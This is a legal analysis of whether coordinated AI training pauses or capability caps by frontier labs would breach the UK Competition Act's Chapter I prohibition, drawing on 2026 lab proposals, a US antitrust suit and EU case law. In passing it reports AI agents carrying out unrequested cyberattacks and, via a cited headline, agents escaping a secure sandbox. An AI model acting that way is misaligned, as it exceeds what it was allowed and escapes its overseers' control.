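# Coordinated AI development pauses and capability caps under the UK Chapter I prohibition

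## What the Chapter I prohibition forbids and how it is applied

The Chapter I prohibition, in section 2 of the UK's *Competition Act 1998*, bans agreements between businesses to restrict competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, usually against price-fixing cartels, but the wording covers much more than prices. It might therefore apply if several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, agreed to slow down together because they thought the technology was moving dangerously fast. On 12 September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. No UK court appears to have ruled on an agreement to slow down, so whether one would be lawful has to be argued from the statute, the CMA's guidance and cases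 about other industries.

Two hypothetical agreements between four rival labs serve as examples. The first is a coordinated pause, an agreement to stop some training or release for a set time or until some condition is met. The labs agree that for six months none of them will train a model larger than the largest it has already trained, though they can keep selling and improving their existing models. The second is a capability cap, an agreement not to build or release models above an agreed level of ability. The labs agree, with no end date, not to release any model that scores above a certain mark on an agreed test. Each lab may still train whatever it likes, and the labs can compete on price, speed and features below the mark, but their customers never get a model that scores above it.

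### The elements of section 2

Section 2 applies to agreements between "undertakings", decisions by associations of undertakings (such as a trade body's rules) and concerted practices. The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) defines an undertaking as any person or entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of funding. A lab engaged in economic activity is therefore covered even if it is a public benefit corporation or is controlled by a charity. An agreement requires only a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate. A concerted practice requires less, because rivals need only knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition and then act accordingly in the market. If the heads of four labs told each other over dinner that they were inclined to hold off on the next training run, and all four then held off, the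 lack of a signed document would be little defence.

The prohibition also requires a link to the UK. Until the end of 2024 it covered only agreements that the parties implemented, or meant to implement, in the UK. Parliament extended it from 1 January 2025 to agreements implemented elsewhere, if they are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. The extension matters because most frontier labs are American and do much of their training outside Britain. The cap is probably easier to bring within the prohibition than the pause, because a lab that withholds a model from British customers is arguably implementing the agreement in the UK. The pause might stop only training runs planned for Texas, and British customers would notice only months later, when a better model is not released. That effect may well be substantial and foreseeable, but it is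 arguable whether it is immediate.

The central requirement is that the coordination has as its "object or effect" the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. Section 2(2) gives examples, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment", which closely describes the AI proposals. The pause limits technical development and the investment that would fund it. The cap limits what the labs supply, and probably technical development too, since few companies will spend billions on a model they have promised not to sell.

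An agreement that matches those words still needs a restrictive object or effect to fall within the prohibition. But the example does not require harm to consumers. The equivalent phrase in section 18, which separately bans abuse of a dominant position, ends "to the prejudice of consumers". Section 2 omits that qualification, and the benefit to consumers is mainly examined later, under the section 9 exemption.

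Some agreements are excluded from the prohibition, so none of this analysis applies to them. One exclusion covers conduct that UK law requires, so if Parliament ordered the labs to pause, they could comply together without breaching the prohibition. This exclusion is narrow. According to the CMA, it essentially covers requirements under UK enactments, which would seem to leave out a US government order, and encouragement from a public authority is not enough. Ministers can also exclude particular agreements for reasons of public policy. They did so in 2020 for groceries, dairy produce and Solent ferry crossings, and in 2021 for carbon dioxide supplies and football broadcasting rights. As of August 2026, none of the orders noted against section 2 concerned AI.

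### The order of analysis

Lawyers follow a settled order, asking first whether there is an agreement or concerted practice, then whether it restricts competition by object and, if not, whether it does so by effect. If it restricts competition in either way, they ask whether section 9 exempts it. The CMA in its own cases, or the claimant in a private one, must prove the agreement or concerted practice and the restriction. The companies must prove that section 9 applies.

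A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that there is no need to examine its actual effects. The CMA's examples include price fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, agreeing to limit output or sales, and paying a competitor to delay launching a product. Agreeing to hold back a technology is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The CMA decides whether an agreement belongs in this category by looking at its content, its objectives, and its economic and legal context, including the nature of the product and how the market actually works. It is supposed to interpret the category narrowly.

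Good intentions are not a defence at this stage. The CMA may consider the parties' intentions but does not have to show that they were bad, and an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also has another aim. The parties can use evidence of pro-competitive effects to show that an agreement of a normally harmful type could do no harm in its particular setting, or even helps competition. They must demonstrate those effects, which must be relevant, specific to the agreement and significant enough. Although the CMA has the burden of proving a restriction by object, in practice the labs would have to produce this evidence themselves. It is not obvious that a lower risk of catastrophe is a pro-competitive effect.

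If the CMA or a claimant cannot prove a restriction by object, they can still try to prove a restriction by effect. They must show an appreciable adverse impact, actual or likely, on at least one of the things companies compete over, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. They must also show what competition would have looked like without the agreement, known as the counterfactual. For the pause, that means working out what the four labs would otherwise have trained in those six months. If two of them were waiting for chips and a third had already decided to stop and fix its security, the agreement changed less than it seems to. The CMA also has regard to a European Commission notice under which agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less do not appreciably restrict competition. Four leading labs would presumably be far above that threshold,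 which does not protect restrictions by object anyway.

Under the CMA's guidance, rivals who cooperate on a project that none of them could have carried out independently will generally not restrict competition by effect, unless a less restrictive form of cooperation would have been enough. A lab might argue that a joint pause qualifies because pausing alone would do it too much harm. This argument seems weak. The CMA has in mind obstacles such as a lack of technical capability, and any lab is capable of not starting a training run. It needs an agreement only to stop its competitors from starting theirs, which is exactly what worries a competition authority. A related rule covers "ancillary restraints", restrictions that a separate and harmless piece of cooperation needs in order to work. Four labs running a joint safety-testing programme could try to attach a pause to it, but they would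 have to show that the programme would be impossible without the pause, not just harder or less profitable.

That leaves section 9, which exempts a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions, all of them at once:

- The agreement must contribute to improving production or distribution, or to promoting technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
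- The restrictions must be indispensable, meaning that the parties could not have achieved the benefit with a lesser restriction.
- The agreement must not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement to slow technical progress is at an obvious disadvantage under the first condition, so the labs would have to argue that safer progress is better progress. The second condition is also difficult to meet, because the CMA defines "consumers" as direct and indirect users of the products that the agreement covers, and a pause is meant to protect many people who have never used a chatbot. The companies must prove all four conditions on the balance of probabilities, with what the CMA calls "cogent empirical evidence". Courts have been strict about that evidence, especially on indispensability.

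The labs cannot ask for permission first. Under the original Act, companies could notify an agreement to the regulator and apply for an individual exemption, with protection from fines while they waited, but that system ended on 1 May 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions for exemption, and bear the risk of being wrong. The exemption lasts only while the conditions are met, so a pause that qualified in its first month might no longer qualify in its fifth. Ready-made "block" exemptions cover some joint research and specialisation agreements, but they are a poor fit for an agreement between four labs *not* to do certain research.

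### Why the classification matters

Whether a pause or a cap restricts competition by object or by effect determines who must predict what unbuilt AI models would have been worth to customers, which is difficult for anyone. If the CMA has to show effect, it must make that prediction. If it can show object, it need not prove any harm, and the labs must try to prove benefits under section 9, where the same uncertainty counts against them. Section 9 is then their main way to avoid an infringement, though perhaps not the only one, since the courts have accepted that some restrictions serving a legitimate public-interest aim fall outside the prohibition altogether.

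US law is harsher on this point. US courts treat certain agreements between competitors, including plain price fixing and agreed cuts in output, as illegal per se. Once a court puts an agreement in that class, the defendants cannot defend it by showing that it did no harm or did some good. For other agreements, courts weigh harms and benefits more fully under the rule of reason. A UK finding of restriction by object resembles a per se finding in that nobody has to prove actual harm, but the parties may still plead section 9. US law has no general exemption of that kind, which helps explain the American debate. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or conduct that needs special protection. In the UK, the statute already contains a general exemption, and the open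 question is whether anyone could prove that its conditions are met.

### How far EU cases count

Parliament modelled section 2 closely on the equivalent EU rule, and much of the useful case law comes from the EU courts. Since Brexit, section 60A of the Act has required UK courts, tribunals and the CMA to aim for consistency with the principles and decisions of the European Court from before the end of 2020. They have a weaker duty to "have regard to" decisions and statements that the European Commission made before then and has not withdrawn.

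They may depart from the old EU case law if they think it appropriate in the light of any of several things:

- differences between the UK provisions and the EU ones;
- differences between UK and EU markets;
- developments in forms of economic activity since the European Court's decision;
- generally accepted principles of competition analysis;
- a later ruling of the European Court;
- the particular circumstances of the case.

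European Court rulings from 2021 onwards therefore do not bind a UK court, but they can give it a reason to depart from an older ruling. Commission decisions made after 2020 do not have that status under section 60A, though a judge can still find one persuasive.

A frontier lab would probably rely on the third and last grounds, since judges deciding cartel cases in the 1980s were not considering AI systems that might help build their successors. But both grounds permit a court to depart from the EU cases without requiring it to, and they could also count against the lab if the court thought that rivalry in innovation matters more in AI than it did in older industries. A UK court also remains bound by higher UK courts, whatever view it takes of the EU cases.

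### What follows from a breach

A prohibited agreement is void, so if one lab broke the pause, the other three could not sue to enforce it. People who suffer loss from the agreement can claim damages. The CMA can also fine each company up to 10% of its turnover if it infringed the prohibition intentionally or negligently. The limit is based on the whole undertaking's turnover, and a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one undertaking. For a lab inside a large technology group, the relevant turnover would presumably be the group's, which could be many times the lab's own.

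A six-month pause might well end before the CMA finished an ordinary investigation. In urgent cases, section 35 of the Act lets the CMA issue temporary directions once an investigation has begun, if it considers them necessary to prevent significant damage to someone or to protect the public interest. In principle, it could direct the labs to stop honouring the pause while it investigated. The labs could block such a direction with evidence that they would probably meet the section 9 conditions, but they might have to produce that evidence within weeks of signing.

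## The 2026 slowdown proposals, and whether rivals have agreed anything

No lab appears to have signed an agreement to pause development or cap capabilities. In 2026 the labs published essays, answered one another on social media and, by OpenAI's account, worked together in private for several weeks. Whether that amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice depends on what each lab proposed and how the others replied.

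### What the labs proposed

The exchange began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for labs to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei's plan has three steps:

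- Each lab gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support".
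- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's proposal is milder than the six-month pause used as an example here. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But rivals that agree to limit their pace are still limiting technical development. Amodei also said labs could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this to reassure the other labs, but a competition lawyer would notice that cartels usually attract members because each can do less without losing ground to the others.

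Rival executives replied quickly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

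Amodei had suggested that the US government could help by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

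Two more announcements followed on 30 November. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident prompted it, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei still opposes a general halt, and considers pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland disagreed, arguing that AI research should pause as soon as possible.

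On the same day OpenAI proposed something much closer to a capability cap. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a cap would forbid labs from going below a certain score.

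Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also thought relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). If he is right, a perplexity cap would close off one way of improving models but leave labs free to compete through another, making the cap both less harmful to competition and less useful for safety.

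### The lawsuit in California

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on anticompetitive agreements. According to the Associated Press, they argue that subscribers get less for their money if the rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

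The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. As Stan noted, they have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They ask for an injunction and triple damages.

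They also argue that, because Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered a slowdown, Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. This seems a little unfair to Amodei, since a careful company with no agreement might ask for the same thing. In the UK, the request would matter less for whether there was an infringement, because companies can break the Chapter I prohibition without knowing it, than for fines, which require intention or negligence. A lab that had publicly called coordination legally difficult could hardly claim it was unaware of the problem.

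No court appears to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026. British subscribers could try to bring a similar claim in the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), which hears appeals against CMA decisions and private competition claims. The CAT can allow one person to sue on behalf of a class of consumers, who are included unless they opt out.

### When a public statement becomes a concerted practice

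An agreement under UK law need not be secret, written or enforceable, so an offer and acceptance on social media could be one. Anyone alleging an agreement here would have difficulty showing what was agreed. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to anything that a rival could check. Altman made one definite promise, to let in outside evaluators, but evaluators do not by themselves limit what OpenAI trains or sells. Nobody named a rate of progress, a model size or a date. Companies can reach an agreement without settling every detail, but a court would need some idea of what the four had agreed to do differently.

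A concerted practice is easier to allege. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the European Court held that each company must decide its own policy independently. A company may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are expected to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them whose object or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. Public statements are hard to classify because rivals will almost certainly hear them, but so will everyone else.

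The leading case on such statements favours the labs. In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), pulp producers had announced their prices every quarter, and the prices tended to match. The European Commission thought the announcements helped them coordinate, but the Court annulled the Commission's main findings. It held that announcing prices to customers was ordinary market behaviour, and that a producer doing so could not be sure what its rivals would do next. Paper makers also had a good reason to want the prices early, since pulp was a large part of their costs. The Court added that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains it.

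But the pulp producers were quoting prices to prospective buyers, whereas Amodei was writing about how fast the AI industry should move and addressing other AI companies among his readers.

The Commission's later case about container shipping is less favourable to them. Fourteen shipping lines had been announcing price increases, usually three to five weeks ahead, as a bare amount per container. The announcements did not bind the lines and gave customers little information about the full price they would pay. The Commission was concerned that each line could use them to test whether its rivals would follow. In July 2016 it accepted the lines' commitments to stop announcing bare increases. Any prices they did announce would show the main components, be binding as maximums, and be published no more than 31 days before taking effect. The Commission did not find an infringement, so the decision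 is weak authority for a UK court, but the same concern applies quite well to AI. A lab that says it might hold off until summer if others do the same gives its customers almost no useful information but tells its rivals a great deal.

The Commission described a similar pattern in its 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it has since replaced. Under them, a genuinely public announcement by one company would not normally be a concerted practice, but it could become part of one if rivals answered with their own, because the exchange might be a way of reaching a common understanding. Four labs endorsing a slower pace on the same day looks a lot like such an exchange. The labs' best reply is that they were discussing public policy, which companies must be free to do, and that none of them disclosed a training schedule.

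A concerted practice also requires a link between what the companies said to each other and what they then did in the market. The European Court made that link easier to prove in *Anic* (1999) by presuming that companies that coordinate and stay in the market take account of what they learned from each other, unless they prove otherwise. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply.

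For that reason, Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may create more legal risk in the UK than anything the four executives posted. The work is probably of little concern if staff from the three labs were designing safety tests. But if they told one another when they planned to start their next training runs, a tribunal could presume that each lab took that information into account, and the lab would have to prove that it did not.

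### Four designs for a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for pausing. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and certain safety thresholds are met. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what binds the labs to stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the risk of each version under US law.

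| Design | What makes the labs pause | US risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs to commission tests, report failures and pause | Considerable, because a court might treat it as an agreed cut in output and illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells every lab when any model fails | In between, because one lab's failure still holds back another's output |
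| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

The order would probably be the same in the UK, but the gaps between the designs would be smaller.

Voluntary pausing looks safe to Felstead because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and US courts do not treat tacit coordination as one. The Chapter I prohibition also covers concerted practices, and even under the voluntary proposal developers would learn of one another's failures. A warning that a certain kind of model can help someone build a pathogen is safety information, but a message such as "Our new model failed on Tuesday and we have stopped training it" also reveals a competitor's plans. If the recipients then stop too, the CMA has evidence of contact followed by matching conduct. The labs could reduce the risk by sending warnings that describe the danger but leave out the sender's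 timetable. Each would then decide for itself how to respond and ideally record its reasons.

An agreement to pause development would plainly count as an "agreement" under Chapter I. The remaining arguments would be about whether it restricts competition, including as an output restriction, and whether section 9 exempts it.

Separate contracts with a shared auditor would not help much if each lab signed because it knew that the others were signing. In 2006 the Court of Appeal, in cases about toys and replica football shirts, held that retailers could collude through a supplier without speaking to each other directly. An auditor could be the same kind of intermediary, and could itself be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the European Court upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that sold no chemicals but had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical producers, knowing the cartel's aims. An auditor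 that only ran tests and published the results would face much less legal risk than one whose reports triggered pauses across the industry.

Running the pause through a trade body would not avoid the problem either. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Forum rule on when members must pause would probably be a decision by an association of undertakings, which the prohibition expressly covers.

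A legal requirement is the safest design, though the statutory exclusion protects only conduct that UK law requires. If Congress ordered the labs to pause, they could still argue that each was obeying the law and that they had agreed nothing among themselves. That argument would be weaker if the law left the labs to decide together how long the pause lasted or what triggered it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves towards a legal requirement by proposing principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a "speed limit" meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

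A pause that depends on the labs' own promises works only if they commit to it, tell each other about failures, check for cheating and penalise it. Felstead (2026) later observed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace. In an ordinary cartel, the most incriminating part would be a trusted outsider inside each member's offices who could confirm that nobody was secretly producing more.

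In the UK, labs would gain less by leaving those features out. The pause would be weaker, and the CMA could still allege a concerted practice based on much looser contact. Writing the terms down clearly might be better, since a lab that later relies on section 9 has to show exactly what the restriction was and why it was needed.

Felstead also doubts that US courts would accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. But Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to a monitored pause triggered by failed tests, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders.

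### When a lab pauses alone

If a lab really does decide by itself to stop training, it has not breached the Chapter I prohibition, however long it stops and however much its customers mind. There is no agreement or concerted practice for the prohibition to apply to. (A dominant company could in theory face a claim under section 18, the separate ban on abuse of dominance.)

Anthropic's delay seems to fit this description. Its reasons concerned its own security and model, and nothing suggests that the delay depended on what other labs did. OpenAI stopped some training in September for its own reasons, according to a Fortune report headed *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (2026). Two labs stopping at different times for different reasons is hardly the parallel conduct that the Commission saw in the pulp market. Even if it were, it would not prove concertation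 under *Wood Pulp II*, because there are other plausible explanations.

A claimant could still use some of the facts. Anthropic had called for coordination in September and had been working with OpenAI on something. It also told the whole industry that pretraining would not start before January, so a rival could safely relax until then. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies rarely more than a few months apart, which would help a claimant prove harm if the delay turned out to be coordinated. Anthropic's best protection would be internal documents from before the announcement that show who decided on the delay and why.

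Conditional promises are riskier. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and if it could verify that they had. This statement honestly describes Anthropic's incentives, but it is also close to an open offer, and a rival that paused in response might be treated as having accepted it.

OpenAI's charter contains an older example, a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead reads the promise to stop competing as unilateral on its own. The promise to assist changes this, because the other project would presumably have to accept the help. A UK court could reason the same way, and might find coordination even without the assistance if the two companies had discussed the promise before OpenAI acted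 on it.

### Whether the prohibition reaches a pact made in California

The European Court also set EU law's test for agreements made abroad in an earlier judgment in the pulp producers' dispute, in 1988. It held that whether the competition rules apply to an agreement depends on where companies implement it, not where they made it. Producers outside the European Community who sold to buyers inside it at agreed prices were implementing the agreement there, even if they had no local offices.

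The UK's implementation test uses the same idea, which suits price fixing better than a pause or a cap. Unlike the pulp producers, who were selling a product, labs under a cap would be withholding one, and it is not settled that staying out of a market counts as implementing an agreement there. The labs would still be selling their weaker models to British customers, which helps the CMA's case. The pause has a more direct link to the UK because Google DeepMind is based in London. If its researchers there shelved a training run because of the agreement, the parties would be implementing part of it in Britain.

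Otherwise the CMA or a claimant could turn to the effects test, which Parliament added in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The test requires a likely effect on trade within the UK that is immediate, substantial and foreseeable, and immediacy would be the hardest of these to show when the effect comes from a model's absence.

The European Court dealt with a similar problem in *Intel* (2017). Intel had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to postpone or cancel laptops containing chips from Intel's rival AMD. Intel argued that this had too little to do with Europe. The Court looked at Intel's strategy as a whole, which was to keep AMD-based Lenovo laptops off the market everywhere, including Europe. It accepted that the conduct could have an immediate effect there, and held that probable effects were enough to meet the foreseeability requirement.

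The case concerned abuse of dominance, but its test was almost word for word the one the UK now uses. The case suggests that a product's absence from the market can be an immediate effect. A lab could answer that Lenovo already had particular laptops in preparation, whereas nobody can say which models a pause would keep from British customers or when they would have been ready. That argument would probably defend a short pause on early research better than a cap on models already waiting for release.

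### What the authorities have said

American officials have been unenthusiastic about the proposals. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He worried that regulation would keep out new rivals while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

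AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration criticised the request, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By June, the FTC and the Department of Justice had also opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead reported that month that several submissions had asked for protection for joint safety work.

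On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU would bring the labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). Judging from Law360's headline, however, the Commission's competition chief sees competition as a way of reducing the risks from AI, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's argument. An invitation from the Commission would not give the labs permission to agree on a pace. As Constantin noted, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only informal safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

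The CMA appears to have made no public statement about a coordinated slowdown, although it has been paying attention to AI. On 24 November the CMA (2026) responded to the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, with a statement about consumer protection.

The CMA could offer AI labs guidance like that it gives on environmental agreements. Under its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), companies planning to cooperate on environmental goals can ask the CMA for informal advice, and the CMA does not expect to fine those that discuss an agreement with it and deal with any concerns it raises. It has published no equivalent for AI safety. A lab could still ask for a private conversation, but the CMA would not have to answer.

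## Irish beef processors: an agreed cut in capacity with a good purpose

If the four labs agreed to pause, the CMA would have an obvious precedent in the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). Ten companies had agreed to shrink their industry, openly and with government encouragement, because they expected heavy losses otherwise. The Court held that their plan was a restriction by object. A UK court would normally follow the judgment because it predates the end of 2020.

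### The rescue plan

Irish beef processors buy cattle, slaughter and bone them, and sell the meat. By the late 1990s they had too many plants. *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008), which advised the Court before it ruled but did not bind it, gives two causes. Companies had received support to build and upgrade plants regardless of demand for beef, and they had needed extra capacity for seasonal peaks that later flattened out. Even at the busiest time of year, capacity exceeded what the industry needed by about 32%.

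In 1998 a study for the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. A ministerial task force reached similar conclusions a year later. In May 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the idea. They planned to remove about 25% of the industry's capacity within a year, enough to process 420,000 cattle annually. A company that left would be paid, and in return would promise:

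- to scrap its plants, sell them outside Ireland, or sell them to the remaining processors as back-up equipment or spare parts;
- not to use the land for beef processing for five years;
- not to compete in Irish beef processing for two years.

The companies that stayed would fund the payments through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. A company that usually processed 50,000 cattle and raised that to 60,000 would owe €210,000, including €110,000 for the extra 10,000 animals. Apart from the levy, the remaining companies could produce as much as they liked, set their own prices and add capacity.

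BIDS discussed the plan with the Irish Competition Authority while drafting it, but the Authority objected and went to court in June 2003. The Irish High Court ruled against the Authority in 2006. It found that the remaining plants could handle all the cattle, that the plan would not reduce total production, and that prices would probably not rise. It concluded that the plan restricted competition neither by object nor by effect. The Authority appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court only whether a plan like this restricts competition by object.

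### Why the plan was a restriction by object

BIDS argued that only obvious cartels belong in the object category. It said that companies "limit production" only if the whole market produces less, and that the remaining processors would still meet the same demand. It added that up to 90% of that demand came from outside Ireland, and that four large Irish retailers had enough buying power to keep prices down.

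The European Court of Justice noted that the Treaty's examples of restrictive agreements (which section 2(2) closely follows) are not a complete list, so it did not have to decide whether cutting capacity is the same as limiting production. It looked instead at the plan, under which some competitors would leave, the rest would run fuller and cheaper plants, and almost three-quarters of the excess capacity would disappear. Without the plan, the companies could have improved their profits only by competing harder or merging. The plan would let them avoid both and share the cost of concentrating the market. The Court thought this conflicted "patently" with the principle that each company must decide its own policy independently.

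Trstenjak explained how closing unused capacity harms competition. A plant has fixed costs however few cattle it processes. If those costs are €6 million a year, they come to €100 per animal at 60,000 cattle and €150 at 40,000. The owner of a half-empty plant therefore has a strong reason to cut prices to win business from competitors. Once a quarter of the industry's capacity has gone, the remaining plants are fuller and their owners have less reason to compete on price. She called this "buying off" competition. She also tested BIDS's argument on a market with two suppliers, each with plenty of spare capacity. If one agrees to close and the other serves all the customers, total output need not fall, but the only competition left is from companies that might enter later.

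The Court found that two of the terms were restrictive in themselves. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining companies from growing beyond their usual volume, so some would probably freeze production. The limits on selling plants and using land were meant to keep out newcomers, who could have taken over an old plant for much less than the cost of building one. The Court reached this view even though these limits and the ban on competing would expire.

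### Where a good purpose counts

The European Court of Justice held that even if the processors had no wish to restrict competition and only wanted to deal with a crisis, this was irrelevant to whether their agreement had a restrictive object. An agreement may have such an object even if it "also pursues other legitimate objectives", and the processors could raise those objectives only when claiming exemption.

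A court deciding whether an agreement restricts competition by object does look at the agreement's objectives, in the sense of what it would bring about if it worked. The court considers why the parties want that result only when it turns to exemption. The beef plan was designed to remove capacity and competitors, and the processors wanted this to save their industry. The six-month pause would stop four rivals from training larger models, and the labs would want this to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

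If a good purpose were enough to avoid the prohibition at the first stage, companies would never reach the second, where they must prove that consumers share the benefit and that the restrictions are indispensable. At the first stage, Trstenjak would consider only facts that cast doubt on whether there is a restriction at all. For example, the parties might not be competitors, the agreement might open up a market, or the restriction might be a necessary part of something harmless. The labs could try the last of these arguments. She placed *Wouters*, the source of the legitimate-objective doctrine, in that category, but the doctrine has its own conditions.

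The rule on mixed purposes predates 2008. In the European Court of Justice's *General Motors BV v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), Opel's Dutch sales company had refused to pay dealers bonuses on cars sold for export. General Motors argued that an agreement has a restrictive object only if restricting competition is plainly its sole purpose or obvious consequence. The Court disagreed. It cited a line of cases that goes back to *Consten and Grundig* (1966), about the distribution of electrical goods in France, and includes two later cases about plastics cartels.

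One case in that line, the European Court of Justice's *IAZ v Commission* (1983), involved safety. Belgian water suppliers feared that washing machines and dishwashers could let foul water flow back into the mains, so they agreed with manufacturers and importers that safe machines should carry a label. But the trade body that issued the labels supplied them only to manufacturers and sole importers. This shut out parallel importers, who bring in goods outside the maker's official channels. At one meeting the trade body described the scheme as a weapon against parallel importers. The Court found that the agreement's purpose was to restrict competition, even though it also protected public health and nobody had shown that every party wanted the restriction.

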